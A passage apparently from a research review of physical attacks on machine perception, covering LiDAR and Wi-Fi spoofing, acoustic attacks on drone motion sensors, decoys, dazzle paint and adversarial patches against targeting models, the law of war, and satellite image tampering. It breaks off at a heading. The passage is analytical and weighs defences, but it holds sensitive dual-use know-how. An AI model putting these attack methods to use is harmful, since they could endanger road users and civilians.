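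Zhang and colleagues list several practical limits on these attacks. The false signal weakens with distance, and hiding a real object takes enough power to overload the receiver. Creating a phantom object at a false angle requires precise control, and making a real object appear somewhere else requires an unbroken series of false signals.

A newer method, demonstrated on Wi-Fi, reproduces the signal changes caused by a whole event. Wi-Fi receivers continually measure how walls and people affect the signal between two devices, and software can use those measurements to detect walking or breathing. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) recorded the measurements during a real event. They then trained a neural network to predict how a panel of electronically controlled reflectors would change the signal, and used the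 network to find the sequence of panel settings that would reproduce the recording.

They call the result, which nobody sees or hears, a *physical deepfake*. Unlike an evasion attack, it would deceive even a perfect model, because the measurements match those of a real event.

The attack fooled three published methods of measuring breathing. In a harder test, the team could not observe the victim's signal directly and estimated it with a separate antenna. A classifier then recognised the intended activity in 58% of cases, compared with 20% by guessing. The attacker needs access to the room, and the team assumed that nothing else was moving in it. Their definition of a physical deepfake also covers cameras, LiDAR and radar, but the team did not demonstrate the method on them.

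### Cameras

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel, and software interprets the pattern as objects. An attacker has to change the light or disturb the electronics, because a camera sends out no pulse that could be delayed.

Bright light aimed at a camera's lens can overload the pixels and hide part of the scene, or produce an image that software misreads. Zhang and colleagues review experiments in which a laser made software misread a traffic light, and others in which strong light corrupted its distance estimates. Some attacks use infrared light, which certain cameras detect but people cannot see. These attacks made software detect objects that weren't there and misread traffic signals.

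A projector can cast a false image onto a road, a wall or another vehicle. People would see the image too, but might well recognise it as a projection. One research team showed its image only in short bursts to get past software that looks for anomalies. Projection works far better in the dark than in daylight.

Strong radio interference can reach a camera's circuits and may alter the small electrical signals that carry the picture. Sound can disturb the motion sensor in a stabilised camera, so that the stabiliser corrects for a shake that isn't happening and blurs the picture. One team used a printed pattern that caused errors in the detector only when sound was also present. Zhang and colleagues suggest future study of whether blur from sound or radio interference could make tracking software lose an object.

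Light-based attacks work less well on nearby objects, which fill more of the picture and show more detail. Those are also the objects a vehicle most urgently has to avoid.

### Motion sensors

The accelerometer in a drone or phone contains a microscopic weight on springs. When the device accelerates, the weight lags behind, and circuits measure how far it has moved. A gyroscope measures rotation from the sideways movement of a vibrating weight. Both sensors give correct readings only if the device's own motion causes the movement they measure.

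Every weight on a spring has a *resonant frequency*, at which small regular pushes build up into a large vibration, as they do on a playground swing. Sound at that frequency can shake the sensor's weight while the vehicle is still. The vibration is fast, but it can look slow because the sensor only takes readings at intervals. Suppose the sensor takes 100 readings a second and the weight vibrates 101 times a second (real numbers are higher). Each reading comes slightly later in the vibration's cycle than the one before, so the readings trace a slow wave that repeats once a second and looks like real movement.

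A drone is particularly vulnerable to such an error because it needs motion readings to stay level. The common PX4 autopilot runs its stabilising loop 400 times a second, according to Zhang and colleagues. If the readings show a false tilt, the motors start correcting it within a few thousandths of a second, long before a slower sensor could reveal the mistake.

The sound source has to be close to the sensor and well aligned with it. Background noise, the mounting and the casing can make the attack fail. Researchers have also produced the vibration with a pulsed laser, but only in a laboratory. Some flight controllers have several inertial sensors with different resonant frequencies, so a single tone is unlikely to affect them all equally.

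### From a false reading to a braking car

Zhang and colleagues reviewed these attacks to find out which could change what a vehicle does. For each type of attack, they drew a graph that starts with the false signal, traces the resulting errors from one part of the software to the next, and ends with a physical result such as a collision. Each link holds only under a certain condition, for example that the software gives LiDAR data more weight than data from the other sensors.

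The graphs also include ratings of each error, such as how precisely the attacker can control it and how steadily it lasts from one scan to the next. Two experts drew each graph independently and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen security researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each point. This is good evidence that the graphs represent the papers faithfully, but the check did not test the attacks.

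In the review, only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning had been tested against sensor fusion. Many of the other 55 might fail when a vehicle's camera and LiDAR data conflict. An error is also much harder to sustain than to cause once. In one study, an attack on a car's prediction software was far less effective over six consecutive frames than in a single frame.

A false obstacle has to appear close to make a car brake hard, and close ones are the hardest to produce. Zhang and colleagues conclude that creating one nearer than 5 metres remains difficult on a modern LiDAR with a robust detector. Much of the difficulty comes from how large a nearby car appears. A car 1.8 metres wide takes up about 20 degrees of the view at 5 metres but only 5 degrees at 20 metres, and it returns roughly 16 times as many points at the shorter distance. The attacker would have to place all of those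 points accurately over a wide angle. Newer LiDARs also vary the timing of their pulses, so the attacker cannot predict when to send the false ones.

The review's example of a more distant phantom, described earlier, avoids this problem. Suppose the car is travelling at 36 km/h, and a phantom appears 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left. It moves to the right at 2 metres per second, like a vehicle pulling out of a side road. The detector finds it in several scans, and the tracking software joins those detections into a path, which it can do even if the detector misses the phantom in a few scans. The prediction software extends the path and calculates that the car and the phantom will reach the same place in two seconds. The planner brakes, although no false points have appeared near the car.

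The attacker still has to move the phantom smoothly through many scans, and the software has to give the LiDAR data more weight than the camera data. Zhang and colleagues think existing equipment could do this, but they analyzed the attack without carrying it out. The attack's success also depends on how the software handles moving objects. Baidu Apollo smooths the paths of objects before it predicts their movement, and may not predict the movement of slow ones.

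They did use recorded driving data to run small experiments on three other ways errors can spread. Switching an object's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracking software discard the car's history. Delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a detector that also used cameras miss a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. An error of less than a metre in the car's own position made another vehicle seem about to accelerate towards it. These results show how sensitive the software can be to errors, but the team inserted each one directly into the data instead of attacking a sensor.

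### Tests on moving vehicles

Spoofing a moving LiDAR is difficult because the attacker has to aim precisely, match the timing of the scan and keep transmitting (*Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, 2026). Sato, Suzuki and colleagues still did it from the side of a private road, starting when the target car was about 110 metres away (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025).

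The researchers used the flooding attack to hide a pedestrian from a car driving at 60 km/h. It succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which is roughly its braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time. The road was straight and flat, they knew the LiDAR's height, and no self-driving software controlled the car.

A more advanced version of the attack targeted a LiDAR designed to recognise its own pulses. At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded every time at distances over 40 metres, but 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector had found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range, so it is hard to tell how much the attack contributed.

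The same team also tested a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h during the attack. In another test, the vehicle was driving at 15 km/h when it stopped for a phantom wall, and it stayed there as long as the attack lasted. These are among the strongest results for a complete vehicle, but the LiDAR was an older model with a predictable scanning pattern, and the obstacle software simply grouped nearby points. The researchers also did not test the effect of adding a camera.

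Yahia and colleagues let Autoware drive a Kia Soul towards their mirrors at 8 km/h. Depending on the mirror's angle, the car stopped for the phantom obstacle either before a turn or abruptly in the middle of one. Collisions happened only in simulation, where a car braked from 25 km/h to a stop in about a second and the vehicle behind hit it. That vehicle used a basic car-following program, so the crash depended partly on how well the program kept its distance.

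### How better detectors accept more phantoms

Testing every detector with real lasers would take too long. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, simulated attacks on driving data from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. The test set has more than 460,000 scans from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. The group tested nine detectors, including one that also used camera images.

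To create phantoms, they copied the LiDAR points of real vehicles into other scans, usually 15 to 20 metres ahead, and removed any points that real objects would have blocked. The phantoms had 100 to 1,000 points. To hide vehicles, they deleted 90–100% of the points in a sector of the scan, using removal rates that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues had measured with real equipment. Both attacks lasted about 3.2 seconds at a time, alternating with equally long periods of normal data.

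The table shows four of the detectors. The phantom column is for the densest phantoms at a fixed place on the road, and the last column is for the widest removal sector.

| Detector | Input | Accuracy score without attack (out of 100) | Phantoms accepted | Real vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | one scan | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | one scan and camera images | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
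| MSF-8f | eight scans | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The more accurate detectors were better at finding vehicles from the few points left, but they also accepted more phantoms. The group thinks the usual training method is partly responsible. To give a detector more examples, developers cut vehicles out of some scans and paste them into others, even where a real LiDAR could not have detected them. A detector trained this way learns to accept objects in odd places, including phantoms.

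The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The group added a memory of earlier scan data to one detector. This helped it find hidden vehicles, but it also accepted more phantoms in five of six settings. The group concluded that the memory probably did not cause the increase, because each attack in that test covered only one scan. Training the same detector with and without pasted vehicles would be a more direct test.

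The results also depend on the scoring rule. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the correct one by at least 70%, measured as the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. If the box for a car 1.9 metres wide is half a metre too far to one side, the overlap is only 58%. The vehicle would then count as hidden, although a real car would still brake for it. For the same reason, the test may undercount phantoms that are close enough to their intended place to cause braking.

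### Recognising the sensor's own pulse

One defence is to make each pulse hard to imitate. Many newer LiDARs vary the time between pulses, originally to avoid interference between nearby LiDARs, and this makes it hard for an attacker to choose where a phantom appears. However, *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that existing attacks could still succeed more than 35% of the time against industry-grade detectors when the LiDAR used random timing.

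Some LiDARs also send pulses in pairs and accept an echo only if the gap between the two pulses is right. Nonaka and colleagues explain why flooding can defeat this check. If the correct gap is 300 nanoseconds, a dense stream of false pulses will probably contain two that are about 290 nanoseconds apart, which may be close enough.

Their own chip design therefore also varies the strength of the two pulses. If the first is sent at 5 units and the second at 3, a distant object may return only a tiny fraction of the light, but it weakens both pulses equally, so the ratio stays 5 to 3. A false pair has to match both the gap and the ratio. In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, an attack corrupted every measurement without this defence, but 73% of measurements survived with it.

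The team got that result indoors by scanning the scene twice, at two laser strengths, and applying the check to the recordings afterwards. Even then, 27% of the measurements were lost. They have not yet shown the chip running the check in real time. They tested only flooding, and say that an attack that relays the LiDAR's own pulses would need a different defence. The same should be true of a mirror, because it returns genuine pulses with the correct gap and ratio.

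More complex pulse patterns also have drawbacks. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues note that doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser power over the same period, which could harm people's eyes. If the LiDAR instead uses part of its permitted power for authentication, its range is shorter. Radar designers can use a similar defence by randomly varying the chirp's frequency pattern.

### Checks over time and between sensors

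Software can also look for physical contradictions. A real car does not appear from nowhere, and it blocks the laser, leaving an empty "shadow" behind it in the scan. Flooding scatters points in a random pattern that should be easy to recognise. But Nonaka and colleagues point out that detecting an attack does not restore the echoes it replaced. The car under attack still needs another sensor, or a safe response such as slowing down.

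Using several scans does not automatically provide such a check. In Zhang, Panse and colleagues' simulations, one detector combined the latest four scans. An attack on only the newest scan hid the target about 47% of the time, and an attack on all four did so about 90% of the time. When the attack stopped, the rate fell to about 15% on the next scan, although the other three it combined were still false. The detector gave most weight to the newest scan, so it recovered quickly after an attack, but the earlier, normal scans gave limited protection when one began.

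Comparing data from different types of sensor is more promising, because a laser pulse that deceives a LiDAR normally has no effect on a radar. Yahia and colleagues added a thermal camera to their test car. The camera showed no temperature difference where the phantom appeared to be, and showed the mirror as a cool rectangle against the warm road. They warn that hot weather can reduce this contrast, and that thermal cameras may miss a small or distant mirror.

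The harder problem is deciding what to do when sensors disagree. At night, a camera may miss a pedestrian whom the LiDAR detects correctly. If the car ignores anything that only one sensor reports, it may hit that pedestrian. If it brakes for anything that any sensor reports, an attacker can stop the car by deceiving just one. LoGoNet, the detector in the table that used camera images, still accepted 37% of the densest roadside phantoms, although the simulated attack changed only the LiDAR data. This shows that fusion can fail, but a result for one detector is weak evidence about fusion in general.

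### What carries over to military vehicles

Military ground robots and drones use many of the same types of sensor as cars, so the same physical principles apply to them. Militaries were deceiving radars long before cars had them. In *range-gate pull-off*, a repeater on an aircraft sends back a copy of the enemy radar's pulse that lines up with the real echo, then gradually delays the copy until the radar is tracking the false echo. A gradual takeover of a GNSS receiver follows the same steps.

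The results for driving software are harder to transfer to ground robots and drones. Zhang and colleagues describe these machines as planning their way around obstacles as they meet them, often without the detailed maps, object tracking and motion prediction of a self-driving car. A robot without prediction software would not brake for the distant phantom in their example. It may also have fewer sensors to compare, which would make a successful attack on one more serious.

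An army would have some advantages over a roadside criminal. It could study a captured vehicle, like the crashed drone in Lohn's example, which would remove much of the guesswork that limits these attacks. It could also use more power and prepare the site. The vehicle's own emissions could help it aim, as they did for Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, who located their target by the infrared light from its LiDAR. But front lines have few straight, flat roads with a clear view for 100 metres, and a flying drone is seldom close enough to attack with sound.

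The consequences would differ too. A robotaxi that stops for a phantom will probably cause a traffic jam or a rear-end collision, but a military vehicle that stops becomes an easy target, so an attacker would not need to make it crash.

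## How do decoys and disguised vehicles mislead automated target recognition?

A painted lorry or an inflatable tank can mislead the model or person interpreting an enemy camera's images, even though the camera is untouched and records the scene correctly. When a decoy works, it is often hard to tell whether it fooled the AI, the crew or both.

### From a signature to a score

A vehicle's *signature* is the pattern it produces in a particular sensor. An ordinary camera records its shape and colour, a thermal camera records the warmth of its engine, and a radar measures how strongly it reflects radio waves. Man-made objects usually look bright to radar because they have smooth surfaces and many right angles, according to *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the American research organisation RAND.

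A recognition model learns from labelled examples which patterns belong to which label. For a new image, it typically computes a raw score z for each label it knows, then converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Suppose a model chooses among three labels and gives "truck" a raw score of 4, and "tank" and "car" a score of 1 each. Its confidence in "truck" is 91%. If paint hides some of the features the model uses and the score for "truck" falls to 2, the confidence drops to 58%. "Truck" still has the highest score, but a drone set to act only above 80% confidence would not act on it.

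A decoy has to raise the model's confidence that it is a real target. This confidence score measures how well the image fits one label compared with the others, so a good dummy truck can score as highly as a real one, especially if the model has no label for dummies.

Decoys and disguises can also target thermal cameras and radar. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* describes decoys whose built-in heat sources make them look like real vehicles to a thermal camera. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* reports that Chinese forces are learning to use coatings and emitters to imitate another vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures, as well as its engine vibration.

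Such copies can fool software and the people who review its findings. An *adversarial pattern* instead exploits the particular features that one model has learned, as in Lohn's triceratops example. It probably wouldn't fool a human reviewer who saw the picture, but the picture might never reach one. An army has to know what the real vehicle looks like to each sensor to build a copy, and something about the enemy's model to design a pattern.

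### Decoys that expose the shooter

China's army tested decoys in a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. According to Defense One, the Blue Force fired on what seemed to be the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the directors stopped the exercise and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. The Red commander had set out dummy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of troops and units, and Blue had revealed the positions of its own guns by firing at them.

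Defense One says the decoys tricked Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, but it doesn't say how many decoys there were, what the targeting software reported, or how a crew without the software would have performed. The explanation also comes from the commander whose plan had worked. The exercise is good evidence that decoys can expose an attacker's guns, but weak evidence about how they affect AI-assisted targeting.

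TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes how a brigade of the American 10th Mountain Division used much the same trap in an exercise, luring its opponents into attacking and revealing their positions. The inflatable guns would have been less convincing without the false radio signals, since real artillery units communicate by radio.

Deception can also gather information on a much smaller scale. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls a night in January 2025 at a command post near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. His unit did not know who held a trench, but it knew that the Russians were listening to the unit's radio. Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to search the trench, apparently with a prisoner. The call had deceived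 people, and the Ukrainians learned from their reaction who held the trench.

### Decoys in Ukraine

The best-documented decoys of the war are drones. AP's *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*, from November 2024, reports that unarmed decoys made up over half of the drones Russia was sending and up to 75% of recent output at the Alabuga factory. The figures come from a Ukrainian electronics expert and an anonymous source familiar with Russian production. Maurin puts the share of decoys at 50% in 2026, although a Ukrinform report he links to gives about 40%.

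The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya are decoy drones fitted with a lens that reflects radar waves strongly, making a light, cheap aircraft look like an armed Shahed on radar. ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes the decoys as indistinguishable blips on military radar screens. Because the radar signature is false, both a radar operator and a recognition model would lack the evidence to tell the drones apart.

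Maurin judges a decoy partly by whether the enemy spends more to attack it than it cost to make. He puts the price of a Russian decoy drone below $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A $500,000 missile would cost at least 50 times as much as the decoy it destroyed. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, a quarter of the price of a $10,000 decoy. Cheap interceptors remove much of the decoys' financial advantage, but a large enough wave of decoys can still keep crews busy while armed drones get through.

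Ignoring suspected decoys would also be dangerous. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia trying to overload Ukraine's air defense with decoy drones* cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that a Gerbera can carry a warhead, detect air defence positions and record the hits of other drones.

Decoys on the ground are harder to count, and the two sides often disagree about what a strike hit. In July 2024 Russia published a video that it said showed an Iskander missile destroying two Patriot launchers and a radar near the port of Yuzhne. Ukraine's air force commander replied that the targets were decoys, intended to make Russia waste expensive missiles. Each side had a reason to prefer its version. A 2023 Kyiv Post report on a company that makes such decoys from scrap materials shows that Ukraine was using them by then.

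Russia also uses dummies. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that China is supplying Russia with more and more inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons that Russian troops had deliberately left visible near well-hidden real ones. This exploits human attention, since a drone operator who finds an obvious target may stop searching. UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) reports false firing positions with mannequins, meant to distract drones that use machine vision. The report is evidence of what Russia intends, but it doesn't show that any drone targeted a mannequin instead of a soldier.

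### Did the stripes fool the AI?

Around the start of June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks covered in white stripes or leaf-like swirls. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares them to the *dazzle* patterns that the British navy painted on ships in the First World War to make it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. The patterns on the trucks seem to be meant to confuse software. They make a truck easier for a person to spot, so they make sense only where drones search without anyone watching.

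In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys explains that dazzle paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer looks like the pictures the model learned from. People can try this without knowing the model in detail, because the training set probably contains few striped trucks.

Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that the stripes painted on Russian vehicles will not stop his unit from destroying them. He has an obvious reason to say so, and UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) gives no figures to support him. He could be right even if the stripes confuse the software, because human pilots still fly many of the drones and can aim at a striped truck by eye.

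Showing that the stripes deceived a model would require comparing its confidence scores for striped and plain trucks filmed from the same distance in similar light. None of these accounts includes such a comparison. Maurin, whose company develops decoys, calls their effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". In his view, a new false signature may work at first, but a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as false. Even then, the decoy may have taken up some of analysts' time.

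The most direct official statement concerns Russian bombers that ground crews had covered with old tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Moore was describing how models behave, presumably based on tests, and did not say that the tyres had caused a missile or drone to miss a bomber.

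### From the screen to the desert

Academic researchers have published measurements that the battlefield reports lack, but most of their early results came from altering stored images. In 2022, the RAND team asked whether an army could use adversarial patterns to hide a valuable vehicle from American surveillance. They attached printed patterns, called *patches*, to a Jeep or laid them beside its route in the high desert, and flew a camera drone overhead. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three models they tested.

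When the team added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. Printed patches were much less effective. From about 100 feet (30 metres), they could make a model detect the Jeep as two separate objects. At greater heights they stopped working, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

RAND concluded that such attacks were a smaller risk to the US military than academic papers implied. The team thought that at the distances from which large surveillance aircraft operate, a patch might have to be the size of a football field, too large for a moving vehicle. They calculated that at the usual video rate of about 30 frames per second, a patch that hid a vehicle in 99% of frames would still leave it visible once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for tracking software to follow it. The calculation treats each frame as an independent chance to detect the vehicle,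 but successive frames look almost the same, so the patch's failures would probably come in clusters, with longer gaps between clusters.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, obtained stronger results outdoors. They printed patches for the roofs of three cars and strips to lay around the cars, then filmed them from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. Their detector, YOLOv3, gives each spot in the image an *objectness score*, its estimate of how likely it is that an object is there. The table shows how much of the normal score remained with a patch in place.

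| Test | Patch on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Digital images | 27% | 14% |
| Printed, filmed from 40 m | 20–34% | 43–75% |
| Printed, filmed from 60 m | 21–75% | no result given |

If the detector normally scored a car at 0.9, a reduction to 20% of that would leave 0.18, and most systems would discard the detection. A reduction to 75% would leave 0.68, which many would accept. The strips were the best method on screen but did worse than the roof patches outdoors.

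In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's accuracy from 56% to 20%, while a pattern designed to fool the model lowered it to 6%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the patch's design, but by this measure about 70% of it came from covering the roof with any pattern. This makes the Russian stripes look more sensible, since an army might get much of the effect by painting vehicles without a specially designed pattern.

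The two field tests used different cameras, models and patches, so the later one does not refute RAND's result, but it does show that 30 metres is not a general limit. RAND had distant surveillance aircraft in mind, but the war in Ukraine has made close range important too, because attack drones fly right up to their targets. At close range, a drone's camera can capture the pattern clearly, but it also captures the vehicle's other identifying features in more detail. Woo and Lee used YOLOv3, an old detector, and, like RAND, gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector.

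Newer designs try to deceive both people and software. *VFACamou* (2026) presents camouflage clothing against drones and notes that people easily spot earlier adversarial patterns. Its own patterns are meant to blend into the surroundings while lowering detection rates. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes related work that limits the pattern to the main colours of a particular landscape. This probably weakens the attack because it leaves fewer patterns to choose from. Many teams also develop vehicle camouflage in simulators, which contain only a few vehicle models and scenes. According to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), that makes the results hard to transfer to real vehicles.

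### What the attacker has to know

The RAND team also measured how much knowing the model helps an attacker. They trained a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time, then attacked it using different amounts of information about the model.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training data and the model's structure | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
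| The structure only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew neither could build a substitute model, design the attack against it and still do most of the damage. However, this test altered stored pictures from a small public dataset, and the substitute was trained on similar pictures. An army would have to guess what its enemy's training data looked like. When RAND blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a mismatch between the two sets of training data, the attack became only slightly weaker.

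Secrecy therefore helps, but not very much by this measure. RAND considered keeping spare models in reserve, so that an army could replace one whose details had leaked. Each spare had to be trained on only a share of the data, which made it weaker. With three models instead of one, accuracy under an outsider's attack fell from 18% to 10–12%. Scrambling the pixels of every image made the attacks much less effective, but reduced the model's normal accuracy by about 20%.

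Retraining is the more practical defence once someone has noticed the deception. RAND expected that a model could easily be protected against a pattern that had already been found. Humphreys says the classifier would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint. Newdick points out that a drone could be trained to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

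Training a recognition model too aggressively on a camouflage pattern could endanger civilians. An analyst named Marijan warns in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana, that such a model may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building.

### Several sensors

A printed pattern has no effect on radar, and paint that confuses a camera may make little difference to a thermal sensor. An army that wants to deceive several types of sensor therefore has to change several signatures at once and keep them consistent with each other. For example, an inflatable launcher that gives off no engine heat would look suspicious to anyone who compared its camera and thermal images.

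RAND simulated a radar disguise by adding bright spots to images of military vehicles, as small metal reflectors would. The detector's accuracy score fell from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%. Real reflectors would also draw attention to the place they were meant to protect, which the enemy could then inspect with a camera. Transmitters that inject false radar echoes might deceive people as well as AI, and if they could, RAND saw no reason for an attacker to use a signal that fooled only the AI.

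The benefit of using several sensors depends on how the system combines their outputs. Suppose a disguise or decoy fools each of three sensors half the time, independently of the others.

| A vehicle is reported when | Disguised vehicle escapes | Decoy accepted |
|---|---|---|
| any one sensor detects it | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| at least two detect it | 50% | 50% |
| all three detect it | 87.5% | 12.5% |

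A self-driving car faces the same trade-off when its sensors disagree. If the disguise fooled each sensor only 20% of the time, a system that follows the majority of its sensors would still miss about 10% of hidden vehicles, so making each sensor harder to fool still matters.

Sensors do not always fail independently. RAND cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three sensor systems failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. A majority vote among the sensors would have given the wrong answer even without an attacker. RAND recommends that the software keep a continuous record of every object, whatever its current label, and match new detections to that record. A decoy would then have to behave like the real thing over time, which is difficult for an inflatable gun that never moves or fires.

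### Ruses, perfidy and misdirected strikes

The law of war permits most of these deceptions. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, allows *ruses*, which mislead an enemy without breaking the law of war or abusing the protection it gives. The article lists camouflage and decoys as examples. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*, which means leading the enemy to trust that the law protects them, or requires them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that trust. An example is pretending to surrender in order to open fire.

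An inflatable launcher and a striped truck are both lawful ruses, because neither imitates something the law protects from attack. Painting a launcher as an ambulance so that its crew can get close enough to kill is perfidy under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I. The Protocol also bans misuse of the red cross emblem, even if nobody is hurt. It isn't clear whether an adversarial pattern would count as perfidy if it made a model label the launcher "ambulance" while any soldier could see what it was. Article 37 refers to an adversary's confidence, and its drafters were thinking of people.

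A lawful ruse can still get civilians killed. If a false signature makes an enemy's targeting system wrongly detect a missile battery in a village, the enemy may strike the village. Corn, the former Cyber Command lawyer, sets out competing views on who would be responsible.

Rule 45 of the *Oslo Manual*, a guide to the law of war by a group of experts, says that someone who seizes control of a weapon system becomes responsible for its use, to the degree and for as long as they control it. Under this rule, a side that took over an enemy drone and flew it into a school would have attacked the school, but a side that only made the drone miss its own forces would be much harder to blame. The *Manual* accepts that assigning responsibility may be impossible if both sides were fighting for control when the drone crashed.

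A broader view considers whether the deceiver could foresee the harm. The *Manual* says that if civilian deaths were foreseeable, the deceiver may be responsible under the general duty to take precautions, even though someone else fired. Article 57 of the Protocol provides a good argument for this, because it requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which include placing decoys. On this view, an army should not put a dummy launcher beside an inhabited block of flats if it could put it in an empty field.

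Corn objects, as described earlier, that treating corrupted data as control could excuse the side that fired. That side chose the weapon, set the confidence threshold and decided how much checking to require, and Article 57 obliges it to do everything feasible to verify its target. But both sides have duties, and a court could find both that the deceiver placed the decoy recklessly and that the attacker failed to check it.

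Corn also asks what precautions an army must take to verify the origin and reliability of the data its targeting systems use, now that such attacks are well known. Marijan's example shows why this question matters even when no decoy is present. If an army retrains its drones to target striped trucks and a drone then hits a delivery van with a striped logo, the Russian paint has influenced the model, but nobody disguised the van to mislead it. The army that retrained the model and sent out the drone would be responsible.

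## How are satellite images falsified, and what have the fakes done?

A satellite image can be falsified without placing a decoy on the ground. In nearly all the public cases, the fake appeared on social media and deceived people there. In laboratories and simulators, researchers have also falsified data at earlier stages, when software processes it before anyone looks at it.

### From orbit to screen

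A satellite stores its pictures on board until it passes a ground station. *Infiltrating the Sky* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the American company Planet Labs as its example. One group of the company's satellites photographs the whole Earth every day at 3.7 metres per pixel, and a smaller group takes pictures to order at 0.65 metres per pixel. Each contact with a ground station lasts only 7 to 10 minutes. At the average rate of 160 megabits per second, a satellite can send 12 gigabytes in ten minutes, so pictures may wait on board from a few hours to several days.

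The ground station turns the signal into an image, software works out which part of the Earth it shows, and the operator stores the image in an archive. A map service, government agency or newspaper may then publish it, and users save, crop and repost copies.

| Stage | What someone could falsify | Who or what receives the error |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | readings of its own position or orientation | flight software and the operators on the ground |
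| Downlink (the radio link to the ground) | the image data | the ground station's software |
| Ground station and archive | the stored image, its date or its coordinates | analysts and automatic image analysis |
| Publisher | the name or logo on the image | journalists and the public |
| User | an edited copy | anyone who sees the copy |

An attacker can also delay or block satellite pictures without falsifying them. Wang and colleagues simulated a customer who keeps the ground stations busy by ordering urgent pictures from the high-resolution satellites. If the other satellites share those stations, their pictures arrive late, or are lost when the onboard storage fills up. This could hide a troop movement from analysts for a while.

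### Interference with imaging radar

Some satellites carry an *imaging radar*, which sends out radio pulses and builds a picture from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The pulse weakens on the way down and the echo weakens again on the way back, so doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its strength. A signal sent from a transmitter on the ground travels the distance only once, so doubling it cuts the signal to a quarter. A strong transmitter on the radar's frequency can drown out the echoes and leave bright bands across the picture.

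An analyst would notice the bands, so this is closer to jamming than to falsification. The interference can also reveal the transmitter. Hackaday's *Open Source ELINT Accidentally from NASA* (2025) describes a similar effect in public data from SMAP, a NASA satellite that measures soil moisture. An amateur found signs of radio transmissions in the data at frequencies that are normally almost silent. SMAP only receives signals at those frequencies and does not use them to make radar images.

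Inserting a believable false object into a radar image is much harder. The radar combines echoes from many points along the satellite's orbit, so a false echo has to change exactly as a real object's would while the satellite passes.

### A false component

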